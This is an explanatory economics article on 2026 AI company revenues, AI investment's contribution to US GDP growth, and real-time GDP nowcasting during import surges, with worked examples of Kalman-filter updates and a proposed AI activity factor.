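The combined run rate rose 7 percent, from 141 to 151, without counting any growth at Anthropic in November, so total demand did not fall. OpenAI's share of the combined figure fell from 50 to 46 percent. Forlini cites OpenRouter data showing that Google's latest model was also taking market share.

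Market share had shifted toward OpenAI in the summer. Its revenue grew by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, while Anthropic's grew by 47 percent, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower quarter to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors', and mentions claims that usage dips in summer. In the autumn, OpenAI disappointed some early testers with a model they disliked.

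Market share depends on which company has the more appealing model at the time, so OpenAI's flat revenue is better evidence about competition than about AI progress. The rise in the companies' total revenue is a better indicator of AI progress, although two months are too few to establish a trend.

### Falling prices and growing use

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the price of a fixed capability falls 35 percent in two months. If all OpenAI's customers had kept buying the same capability at the falling price, flat revenue over those two months would mean that their usage had grown 53 percent.

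The real effect is probably much smaller. Many customers move to the newest model instead of buying last year's capability more cheaply, and subscribers pay the same monthly fee even when the cost of serving them falls. Subscription revenue also doesn't reflect growth in use, since someone who doubles their chatbot use still pays the same fee.

Prices per token can also be misleading. Soto and colleagues point out that a more capable model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for the same task. If the price per token doubles and the model needs a quarter as many tokens, the task costs half as much, but a forecaster who tracked posted token prices would conclude that AI was becoming more expensive.

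Whether cheaper AI raises revenue depends on how much more of it customers use. If the price halves and use triples, revenue rises by 50 percent. If use grows by only half, revenue falls by 25 percent. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times its level a year earlier (Kitson 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). Because prices fell, quality-adjusted use grew even more, to as much as about 156 times (12 × 13) its level a year earlier if the price of everything Anthropic sold fell 13-fold, the rate Epoch found.

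### Suppliers that finance their customers

If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory spends $6 billion of it renting the cloud company's computers, the cloud company's revenue rises by $6 billion without anyone outside the two companies paying for AI. The computers may train better models, but the revenue is not evidence that customers want the product.

Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39 percent to $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Ehsan notes that Amazon does not disclose how much of that came from Anthropic. Nvidia has also invested in companies that buy its chips, including OpenAI and CoreWeave.

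An analyst can estimate how much this matters by checking whether the laboratory's customers cover its costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in that quarter, so customers covered nearly all its costs. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore, and expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year. Much of what OpenAI pays its suppliers must therefore come from investors, which helps explain why the report of flat revenue hurt Oracle and CoreWeave so much on December 4.

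Adding up revenue along the supply chain also counts the same spending more than once. If a customer pays an AI laboratory $100, the laboratory pays a cloud company $60 and the cloud company pays a chipmaker $30, the three companies report $190 in total revenue, although the customer spent only $100 on AI.

### Forecasting with revenue

Forecasters often plot revenue on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth makes a straight line, and extend the line to estimate when AI revenue would reach some share of the economy or how much computing the laboratories could afford. The result depends heavily on the period chosen. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to Willison (2026). At that pace, about 44 percent a month, it would have reached roughly $350 billion by the end of October, more than four times the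 actual figure. Extending the 12-fold yearly growth would make Anthropic's revenue about as large as the world economy within three years.

Companies' own forecasts have erred in both directions:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024: revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025 | About $13 billion |
| Anthropic, early 2025: revenue of $12 billion in 2027, or $34.5 billion at best | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |
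| Anthropic, 2026: run rate above $50 billion by the end of July | $65 billion reported in mid-August |
| OpenAI, 2026: internal target of roughly $62 billion for the fourth quarter | $50 billion at the end of November |

The third forecast comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and the fourth is inferred from a shortfall of nearly 20 percent. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also told Fortune that Anthropic would probably pass OpenAI in revenue within a year, and it has now done so by either accounting method. The four forecasts are not a fair sample, since they are only ones that happened to become public, but they suggest that companies underestimated the early growth and that OpenAI then expected it to last longer than it did.

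Spending commitments also imply a revenue forecast. Anthropic has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages about $106 billion a year, well above its $81 billion run-rate revenue. Some of the contracts require payment even if Anthropic uses less capacity. A long revenue shortfall could therefore slow later AI progress by limiting laboratories' spending on new computing, even though it would show little about the quality of today's models.

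## AI investment in US growth figures, 2025 and 2026

GDP counts only the value added inside the country, so it avoids the double counting that comes from adding up revenue along the AI supply chain. Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth since the start of 2025 still range from about zero to more than a percentage point. Economists mostly used the same official data but disagreed about which spending to count as AI, how to treat imported equipment and what to compare the result with.

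### Subtracting imported equipment

**GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports**

Suppose a cloud company spends $100 million on servers, and $80 million of that goes to foreign suppliers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $80 million, so GDP is $20 million higher than it would have been without the purchase. That $20 million is the American share of the work. Subtracting imports removes only the foreign part of the investment figure.

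US GDP figures subtract imports of AI equipment but also count that equipment as investment. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, finds that in the third quarter of 2026 investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers, parts and semiconductors subtracted, so the net contribution was close to zero. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) makes the common mistake of treating the subtraction as a loss. It reports an analysts' estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the same quarter, and concludes that AI investment is holding growth back.

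### The Federal Reserve economists' estimates

Soto and colleagues estimate the contribution of each kind of investment roughly as follows:

**contribution ≈ share of GDP in the previous quarter × annualised growth in volume**

In the last quarter of 2025, investment in computers ran at an annual rate of $325 billion, or about 1.05 percent of GDP. It added 0.59 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, so its volume must have grown at an annual rate of about 56 percent (1.05 × 0.56 = 0.59), or 14 percent in the quarter. Its dollar value grew by 18 percent, so part of the increase came from higher prices.

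Soto and colleagues subtract net imports of computers and parts from the investment total. Some imported computers go to households, so the researchers count only a fraction of these net imports, equal to the share of capital goods in combined imports of capital and consumer goods. If that share is 60 percent, they count an import drag of 1 percentage point as 0.6 points. The table shows their results in percentage points of annualised growth.

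| | Software | Computers | Data centres and power | Net imports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.08 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2025, second quarter | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 2025, third quarter | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.06 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2026, first quarter | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.06 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

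In the first quarter of 2026, investment contributed 1.18 points and net imports subtracted 0.45, for a net contribution of 0.73 points to the 2.1 percent growth. In the previous quarter, investment contributed 0.75 points and net imports subtracted 0.61, for a net contribution of 0.14. The net contribution averaged 0.56 points over all five quarters, of which software accounted for 0.35. Software has the weakest link to AI of any category, because it includes payroll systems, games and everything else that firms buy or write.

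Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* attributes a different figure to Soto and colleagues for the first quarter of 2026, with AI contributing 0.63 points of 1.6 percent growth. A revision of the official data probably explains the difference. In May, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, put growth at 1.6 percent. In June, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised the figure to 2.1 percent, mainly because BEA had revised imports down. Lower imports of computers would also raise AI's net contribution. If this explanation is right, the revision added 0.10 points to AI's contribution and 0.40 to everything else. BEA has since raised its growth estimate for that quarter again, to 2.5 percent.

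Revisions change AI's share of growth more than its contribution in percentage points. Soto and colleagues put AI's contribution in the last quarter of 2025 at 0.14 points, which was 28 percent of the 0.5 percent growth reported when they wrote. The latest growth figure for that quarter is 0.2 percent (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If AI's contribution did not change, its share is now 70 percent.

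### Other estimates and the choices behind them

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) examines how data centres appear in the national accounts and collects several earlier estimates. In one of these, the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to information-processing equipment and software.

| Estimate | Period | AI's contribution | What it counts |
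|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | Information-processing equipment and software, without subtracting imports |
| J.P. Morgan | First half of 2025 | 1.1 points | AI-related capital spending, without subtracting imports |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by industry | First half of 2025 | 0.6 points | Output of technology industries |
| Soto and colleagues | January 2025 to March 2026 | 0.56 points | Software, computers, data centres and power, less part of computer imports |
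| Carpinelli and colleagues, by spending | First nine months of 2025 | 0.4 points | Information-processing equipment and software, less technology imports |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | About zero | AI investment, less imports |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | About zero | Computers and software, less imports of computers and semiconductors |

Furman's percentage is so high partly because total growth was low. GDP fell in the first quarter of 2025, when companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs. The Goldman Sachs estimate comes from the bank's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, who argued early in 2026 that much of the AI spending had raised output in Taiwan and South Korea rather than in the US.

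*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used a wider definition that includes research and development. It found that AI-related categories contributed significantly to GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. The wider definition covers the cost of training models, which the national accounts treat as investment in research even when a laboratory rents the computers.

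Carpinelli and colleagues also estimated AI's contribution by industry, using value added, which is an industry's sales minus what it buys from other firms. This method includes income from data centres that are already running, which a count of new investment leaves out. According to their figures, a rack of Nvidia's advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. They therefore expect AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment has.

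This forecast assumes that the racks stay fully rented at list prices, although large customers usually negotiate discounts. It also assumes that most of the services go to final users. If a carmaker rents a rack, the rent is a cost of making cars and does not add to GDP directly. The industries in the calculation do much work unrelated to AI.

The estimates that subtract imports could be too low. Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in California, pays $10,000 to have it made in Taiwan and sells it to an American cloud company for $30,000. If the accounts record a $30,000 import but miss Nvidia's $20,000 export of design services, the chip appears to add nothing to US GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the official data may miss some of this income and may not count some servers as investment.

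### Extending the trend from before 2023

All these estimates count whole categories of spending, including software and computers that firms would have bought without AI. The baseline method is meant to remove that part by extending the pre-boom trend and attributing only spending above it to AI.

In data published by Soto and colleagues, investment in computers rose from an annual rate of $144 billion in the first quarter of 2021 to $155 billion in the last quarter of 2022, or about 1.1 percent a quarter. At that pace it would have reached $179 billion by early 2026. It actually reached $384 billion, and this method attributes the $205 billion difference to AI.

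The estimated excess depends heavily on where the baseline ends. If it ends one quarter earlier, when investment was $164 billion, trend growth is 2.2 percent a quarter, the counterfactual for early 2026 becomes $222 billion, and the excess falls to $162 billion.

The same data allow a placebo test on the growth estimates. Repeating the calculation for 2022, almost all of which came before ChatGPT's release, gives an average contribution of 0.34 points. Software alone contributed 0.32 points that year, nearly as much as the 0.35 it has averaged since the start of 2025. Subtracting the 2022 baseline leaves about 0.22 of the 0.56 points attributable to AI. But 2022 may have been an unusually good year for software, which contributed an average of 0.12 points in 2023 and 2024. Using those two years as the baseline raises AI's contribution to about 0.33 points, although that baseline already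 includes some spending on AI equipment.

Whatever the baseline, the method attributes every later departure from the trend to AI. Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 10 in October 2025, which gave companies a reason to replace old computers. A tax law passed in July 2025 let firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once. Both probably raised computer investment for reasons unrelated to AI. The method can also understate AI spending if cloud companies paid for AI servers partly by buying fewer ordinary ones, because ordinary investment would then have fallen below its trend.

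The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* uses a longer baseline, from 2011 to 2022. It estimates that if the official data fully included the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, GDP would be about 0.4 percent higher than reported and about 0.6 percent higher than it would have been without an AI boom. This implies that the official data show an AI effect of only about 0.2 percent. These figures describe the level of GDP, so an effect of 0.6 percent that builds up over two years adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth each year.

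Including all of those companies' spending would overstate the effect on the United States, because they also build data centres abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. Much of the spending is also not on AI. At Amazon, the largest spender, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of property and equipment at the end of 2025.

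### Tariffs and AI equipment

Tariffs affect both AI investment and the imports that economists subtract from it. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) had a language model judge how relevant each of more than 18,000 categories of traded goods is to building and running AI infrastructure. The 645 most relevant categories, which include cooling, power and telecoms equipment as well as chips and computers, made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. Imports of these goods grew 73 percent between 2023 and 2025, while other imports grew 3 percent.

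Waugh then estimated what the trade deficit would have been if AI-related trade had grown only as fast as other trade. The following figures are consistent with each other if AI-related imports were about $379 billion in 2023, although *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) gives that amount as the total for 2025.

1. AI-related imports in 2025 were 379 × 1.726 = $654 billion.
2. At the pace of other imports they would have been 379 × 1.025 = $388 billion, so the extra imports come to about $265 billion.
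3. Extra AI-related exports, calculated the same way, were $71 billion.
4. The goods trade deficit was therefore 265 − 71 = $194 billion larger than it would have been, or about 16 percent of the total.

This is also a baseline method, with non-AI goods as the comparison group. Its weakness is that tariffs fell mostly on that group. At the end of 2025 the average tariff was 12.1 percent on non-AI goods but 4.5 percent on AI-related goods, because about 69 percent of the AI-related goods were exempt. Some of the gap in growth must therefore reflect tariffs holding back non-AI imports. Tariffs cannot explain all of it, since the two groups began to diverge in early 2024, a year before the new tariffs. Electronics stayed exempt after the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs in February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Tariff Exemptions*.

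The threat of a tariff can raise copper imports in a way that looks like AI demand. Waugh's most relevant group includes refined copper, whose import value has risen by 150 percent since 2023. Data centres use a lot of copper, but in early 2025 traders also rushed it into the United States because President Trump was threatening to tax it.

Buying ahead of tariffs also shifts AI's measured contribution to growth from one quarter to another. Soto and colleagues estimate that computer imports subtracted 0.49 points in the first quarter of 2025 and almost nothing in the next two, although investment in computers kept growing. Companies that imported computers before the April 2025 tariffs and installed them later would produce this pattern. The national accounts should record the uninstalled computers as inventories, which Soto and colleagues do not count. If companies did this, the estimate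 is too low for the first quarter (0.50) and too high for the second (1.01), so the average of the two, about 0.75, is safer to use. The problem may return in late 2026, because Kommersant links the third quarter's surge in imports to a 15 percent duty on polysilicon products that was due on December 4.

Economists need a model of the whole economy to separate the two forces fully. *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse* (Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues, 2026) uses one to explain why US imports rose in 2025 despite the highest tariffs since the Great Depression. The model includes tariffs that vary by good, inventories and an AI investment boom.

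### Growth that would be missing without AI

An accounting share is not an estimate of how much slower growth would have been without AI. Platypus Economics' *The economy grew mostly AI did it* attributes more than three-fifths of US growth over five quarters to AI-related spending, and points out that the figure is not a counterfactual. For a counterfactual, an analyst has to include effects on the rest of the economy:

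**growth lost without AI = net accounting contribution + spending out of AI wealth − other activity that AI displaced**

People spend more when their shares rise, and this wealth effect appears in consumption, not in the investment figures. Economists often estimate that households spend about 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. If AI had raised that wealth by a hypothetical $5 trillion in a year, the extra spending would be $150 billion, or about 0.5 percent of GDP. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes much of the 3.8 percent growth in consumption in the third quarter of 2026 to gains in share prices.

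AI investment also displaces other activity, an effect economists call crowding out, because data centres compete with other projects for builders, electricity and credit. Baker reports that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and that computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. But crowding out cannot be the only reason that investment in other buildings fell. Baker also mentions the deportation of construction workers, and interest rates have risen for reasons that economists dispute.

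Starting from the average of 0.56 points, if the wealth effect added 0.5 points and displacement subtracted 0.2, growth would have been 0.86 points lower without AI. If displacement subtracted 0.8, growth would have been only 0.26 points lower. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to choose between these cases. Furman qualified his own estimate in a similar way, suggesting that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and that faster growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the difference.

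### Inferring expected growth from investment

Companies invest because they expect a return, so their AI investment is evidence of how much growth they expect. The economists Wachter and Wachter use it to infer those expectations. A simple calculation illustrates the idea, though it isn't their method. Suppose companies invest $400 billion a year in AI equipment that lasts five years, and want a return of 10 percent. Each $100 of equipment must then earn about $30 a year after running costs: $20 to replace it and $10 as the return. After five years the companies own $2 trillion of equipment, which has to earn $600 billion a year, or about 2 percent of GDP. Customers will pay that much only if AI is worth at least as much to them. If all of that value is new output, the companies expect AI to add about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

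Several different beliefs could justify the same spending. A company that saw a one-in-five chance of a 10 percent rise in GDP and otherwise no gain would invest about as much as one certain of a 2 percent rise. Companies may also expect to take customers from each other or from older products, which would earn them a return without raising total output. Low taxes and cheap credit also increase investment, even if expectations stay the same.

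The productivity gains expected from AI had not appeared in the statistics by the end of 2025. The San Francisco Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* reports that productivity growth, adjusted for utilisation, has been slightly below its historical average since ChatGPT's release. The article models how households and firms behave when they expect gains that have not yet arrived. If they spend more in anticipation, AI can raise GDP before it raises productivity.

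### AI progress and the growth figures

Even a perfect estimate of AI's contribution to growth would not measure technical progress. According to the METR data that Soto and colleagues publish, the longest 50% time horizon of any model rose from 2 hours in the second quarter of 2025 to 5.9 hours in the fourth. Over the same period, their estimate of AI's contribution to growth fell from 1.01 percentage points to 0.14, mostly because of imports and software spending.

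*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US production of AI, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. Better algorithms contributed most, followed by more efficient hardware and more data centres. Without the quality adjustment, the AI sector produced only about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of GDP. Investment figures miss gains from better algorithms, which can double what a server does without anyone buying new hardware. If companies then need fewer servers, the improvement could even lower AI's measured contribution to growth.

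## Real-time growth estimates during the import surges of 2025 and 2026

BEA publishes its first estimate of a quarter's growth about a month after the quarter ends. A nowcast gives an earlier estimate, using the data already available. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has published one, called GDPNow, since 2014. Surges of imports pulled its estimates down sharply in early 2025, when many of the imports were gold bars, and again in the second quarter and late November of 2026, when many were probably equipment for AI. GDPNow has no separate estimate for AI, but its statistical method could also track AI activity.

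### Common factors and the Kalman filter

Monthly data arrive on different dates. A survey of manufacturers appears on the first working day of the following month, the jobs report usually a few days later, and retail sales around the middle of the month. The full trade report comes out about five weeks after the month ends.

A dynamic factor model fills the gaps by exploiting the fact that many series move together. When the economy strengthens, factories get more orders, shops sell more and employers hire. The model attributes this shared movement to a factor that nobody observes directly:

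**series this month = loading × factor this month + noise**

**factor this month = ρ × factor last month + new shock**

If ρ is 0.8 and the factor was 1 last month, the forecast for this month is 0.8 before any data arrive. In the regression for Nvidia's shares, the factors were known figures such as the market's return. Here the analyst has to infer the factor from the series, and the Kalman filter does so one release at a time:

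**new estimate of factor = old estimate + weight × surprise**

**weight = loading × P ÷ (loading² × P + R)**

The surprise is the published figure minus the model's forecast of it. P is the variance of the error in the previous estimate of the factor, and R is the variance of the series' noise. A release therefore gets a large weight when the factor is uncertain and the series is reliable.

In an invented example, all series are measured in standard deviations from their average. The old estimate of the factor is 0.2, P is 0.5, and a manufacturing survey has a loading of 1 and an R of 0.5.

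1. The model forecasts a survey reading of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.
2. The actual reading is −0.6, so the surprise is −0.8.
3. The weight is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.
4. The new estimate of the factor is 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.2, and P falls to 0.25.

If growth is 2 + 1.5 × factor, the nowcast drops from 2.3 to 1.7 percent. A reading of 0.2 would have left the nowcast unchanged, because the model had already predicted that value.

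Retail sales come next, with a loading of 1 and an R of 1. The model now predicts −0.2 and the actual figure is 0.8, so the surprise is 1.0. The weight is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2, so the factor rises by 0.2 to 0 and the nowcast rises to 2.0 percent. The analyst can split the total change of −0.3 points into −0.6 from the survey and +0.3 from retail sales.

This split depends on the order of the releases. If both came out on the same day, the analyst would measure both surprises against the original forecast of 0.2 and give them joint weights of 0.4 and 0.2. The survey would contribute 1.5 × 0.4 × (−0.8) = −0.48 points and retail sales 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.18 points, for the same total of −0.3. Revisions to older data and new estimates of the loadings also change a nowcast, so a complete split includes them as separate items.

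### How GDPNow uses the factor

GDPNow estimates one factor from 126 monthly series, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model* (2025). It uses the factor to forecast months of data that are not yet available, and then estimates 13 components of GDP, such as equipment investment and net exports, largely from the monthly data that BEA itself uses. A bridge equation converts the monthly figures into a quarterly component. For most business buildings it is:

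**growth in investment = 0.95 + 0.97 × growth in construction spending**

If construction spending is falling at an annual rate of 4 percent, the equation gives a fall of 2.9 percent. GDPNow usually averages such estimates with a separate quarterly model's forecast, then adds up the components.

On September 2, 2025, a weak manufacturing survey pushed GDPNow's estimate of the factor for August well below its earlier forecast. Patrick Higgins, who developed GDPNow, explains in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times* (2025) that this was part of the reason its growth estimate fell from 3.5 to 3.0 percent. The factor later recovered.

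### Gold imports in early 2025

On February 28, 2025, GDPNow's estimate for the first quarter fell from 2.3 percent growth to a 1.5 percent contraction, mainly because imports jumped in January. Pendered (2025) explains in the Atlanta Fed article *GDPNow* that owners were moving gold into the United States in case new tariffs covered it. Gold imports rose from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January and accounted for 60 percent of the increase in the goods trade deficit.

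To calculate GDP, BEA subtracts imports to cancel out the spending on them that is counted in other components. Moving a gold bar from a vault in London to one in New York involves no such spending, so BEA leaves this kind of gold out of GDP. GDPNow's trade data included it.

The gold was hard to identify in the official US data. The advance trade report, which comes out about a week before the full one, includes gold bars in the broad category of industrial supplies and materials. Even the full report classes the bars as "finished metal shapes", and BEA publishes separate figures for gold only later that morning. In *The Switch*, Higgins (2025) notes that Swiss records showed the surge earlier, with gold exports to the United States rising from under $400 million a month in early 2024 to $17.2 billion in January 2025.

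On March 6 the Atlanta Fed began publishing a second version of GDPNow that excludes gold. The bank normally leaves the model's code alone until a quarter's first official GDP figure is out, and had made an exception only once before, during the pandemic in 2020. When run on the data available on February 26, just before the January trade figures came out, the new version gave almost the same estimate as the standard model, so the adjustment changed the estimate only once the gold appeared in the trade data.

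Higgins also calculated the largest effect the gold could have had. If gold imports had stayed at their January and February average through March, they would have been $22.2 billion a month above the previous quarter's average, or about $266 billion at an annual rate, which is 0.9 percent of GDP. Growth figures are annualised, so a 0.9 percent change in one quarter's GDP counts as about 3.6 percentage points of growth. The actual gap between the two versions was a little over half that when Higgins wrote in April, partly because the model forecast lower gold imports for March.

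The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow estimates changed throughout April 2025. investingLive's *Atlanta FedGDPNow moves to -2.8% from -3.7% last* (2025) reports April 1 estimates of −3.7 percent from the standard model and −1.4 percent from the version adjusted for gold trade. By April 24 they were −2.5 and −0.4 percent, according to investingLive's *Atlanta GDPNow growth estimate adjusted for exports and imports of gold* (2025). The table compares the final estimates, from April 29, with BEA's first estimate, released a day later. Its figures are in percentage points and are rounded.

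| | Standard | Without gold | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net exports | −5.3 | about −4.1 | −4.8 |
| Inventories | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.25 |
| Everything else | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Growth | −2.7 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

The standard model's figure for net exports comes from FRED's *Contributions to percent change in GDPNow* (2025). The figure without gold assumes that the two versions of the model differed only in trade. Higgins (2025) calls the versions otherwise essentially identical in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter*.

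Removing gold halved the error, but most of the rest came from medicines, which companies had also rushed to import. These should have appeared in inventories and offset the imports, but the monthly inventory data missed them. BEA added its own estimate for March, which no model of published data could have anticipated. The same gap later distorted GDPNow's estimate of second-quarter growth, which fell by about 1.1 points in late June when the model adopted BEA's higher first-quarter inventory figure.

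The standard model's estimate of net exports was the closer one, but only by accident, because the gold it wrongly included offset its underestimate of other imports.

BEA's own figure has since risen from −0.6 percent in September 2025, according to FloorDaily's *Q2 GDP Revised Up to 3.8% in Third Estimate* (2025), to +0.1 percent after the 2026 annual update, according to Brown.

### AI equipment imports in 2026

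GDPNow's first growth estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 3.7 percent, and it rose to 4.3 percent by May 21. On June 1 it dropped from 3.8 to 3.0 percent, with net exports accounting for 0.55 points of the drop, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* (2026). *Booming AI Imports Depressing US GDP, Though Not Final Sales*, a post on the investment research blog Yardeni QuickTakes, reports that the estimate was 1.4 percent by late July, after more trade data. Net exports were subtracting 1.3 points, which the post attributes to a sharp rise in AI-related imports.

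Final sales to private domestic purchasers, meaning consumer spending plus private fixed investment, were growing much faster than GDP. This measure leaves out trade, inventories and government spending.

| Second quarter of 2026 | GDP growth | Private final sales |
|---|---|---|
| GDPNow, late July | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| BEA, July 30 | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| BEA, August 26 | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| BEA, November 25 | 2.2% | 4.6% |

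For the second quarter of 2026, GDPNow came within 0.1 points of the first official figure for GDP but underestimated private final sales by a full point, so errors in other components must have offset that miss. Its last estimate was 1.6 points too high for the fourth quarter of 2025 and 0.8 points too low for the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average error of about 0.5 points before the pandemic.

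BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that telecommunications equipment, semiconductors and industrial equipment led the increase in capital goods imports. Much of the increase was probably for AI, although BEA does not say so. In the November figures, net exports subtracted 1.10 percentage points from growth and falling inventories subtracted 0.53, so trade accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between GDP and private demand.

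Private final sales don't cleanly measure AI's effect either, because they count an imported server in full, while in GDP the import offsets the investment. They were also strong only relative to GDP. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) shows that they were still below their 2023–2024 trend.

The pattern returned in late November 2026, in the nowcast for the fourth quarter. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) lists each component's contribution after every update, so readers can calculate the changes by subtraction. GDPNow's growth estimate was 2.9 percent on November 25.

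| Change in points | Nov 27: advance trade and inventories | Dec 1: manufacturing survey, construction | Dec 3: services survey, car sales | Dec 4: jobs report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 0.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Equipment | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Net exports | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Everything else | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| New nowcast | 1.9% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

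The trade data on November 27 lowered GDPNow's estimate of net exports' contribution to growth by 1.4 points and raised the contribution of equipment investment by only 0.5. Some of the imports may have gone into inventories or consumption, but GDPNow also has limited information at that stage. As with gold, the advance report gives only a total for a broad category, in this case capital goods, so the model has to estimate how much of it is computers.

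Neither release on December 1 measures household spending, yet the estimate of consumption rose by 0.8 points. The rise must have come mainly through the common factor, and the jobs report reversed most of it three days later. The headline growth estimate moved between 1.8 and 3.1 percent within a week, with no news about AI.

### A nowcast of AI activity

To track AI, an analyst could add a second factor to the model:

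**series = λ × general factor + γ × AI factor + noise**

The difficulty is telling the two factors apart. Restaurant sales depend on the general economy but hardly at all on AI investment, so the analyst can set their γ to zero. This restriction alone is not enough. Suppose restaurant sales are 1 standard deviation above normal and data-centre construction is 2 above. Two models fit equally well:

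| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 1 | 1 |
| AI factor | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Restaurant sales | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Data-centre construction | 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1.5 = 2 | −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2.5 = 2 |

A series that depends only on the AI factor distinguishes Model A from Model B. METR's time horizons are a good candidate, because a strong quarter for the economy does not make existing models better at tasks. Suppose the horizons are 1.5 above their trend. Model A fits this with a γ of 1 and a λ of 0. Model B needs a λ of −1 (−1 × 1 + 1 × 2.5 = 1.5), which would mean that a stronger economy makes AI worse. Setting the λ of time horizons to zero rules out Model B.

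The analyst could instead assume that the two factors are unrelated, but cheap credit can lift both the whole economy and AI investment. The analyst can test any further zeros by fitting the model with and without them. If the fit is much worse with them, at least one zero is wrong.

The Kalman filter then divides each surprise between the factors. Suppose construction has the loadings of Model A and a noise variance of 0.75, and the errors in the two factor estimates are independent, each with a variance of 1. A surprise of 2 raises the general factor's estimate by 0.5 and the AI factor's by 1.0. If restaurant sales and other data have already cut the error variance of the general factor's estimate to 0.2, the same surprise raises that estimate by only 0.1 and the AI factor's by 1.1.

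The indicators that Soto and colleagues published in July 2026 could supply the data. They list the series separately. The loadings below are suggestions.

| Indicator | New figures | λ (general) | γ (AI) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizons | When METR tests a model | 0 | + | Mostly software tasks, and no measure of cost |
| Cost of a chip per unit of computing | With each new chip | 0 | − | Leaves out most other costs of running AI |
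| Data-centre construction | Monthly | + | + | Buildings are a minor part of a data centre's value |
| Share of firms using AI | Every two weeks | Small | + | Does not show how intensively firms use it |
| Restaurant sales (not in the note) | Monthly | + | 0 | Helps only to identify the general factor |

In such a model, a result can count as a negative surprise even when it shows rapid growth. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the model forecasts that a 40-hour horizon will reach 80 hours after that time. If the next result is only 60 hours, the surprise is log₂(60 ÷ 80) = −0.42 doublings. With a weight of 0.3, the estimate falls by 0.12 doublings, to about 73 hours, which is still more than 80 percent above the original 40.

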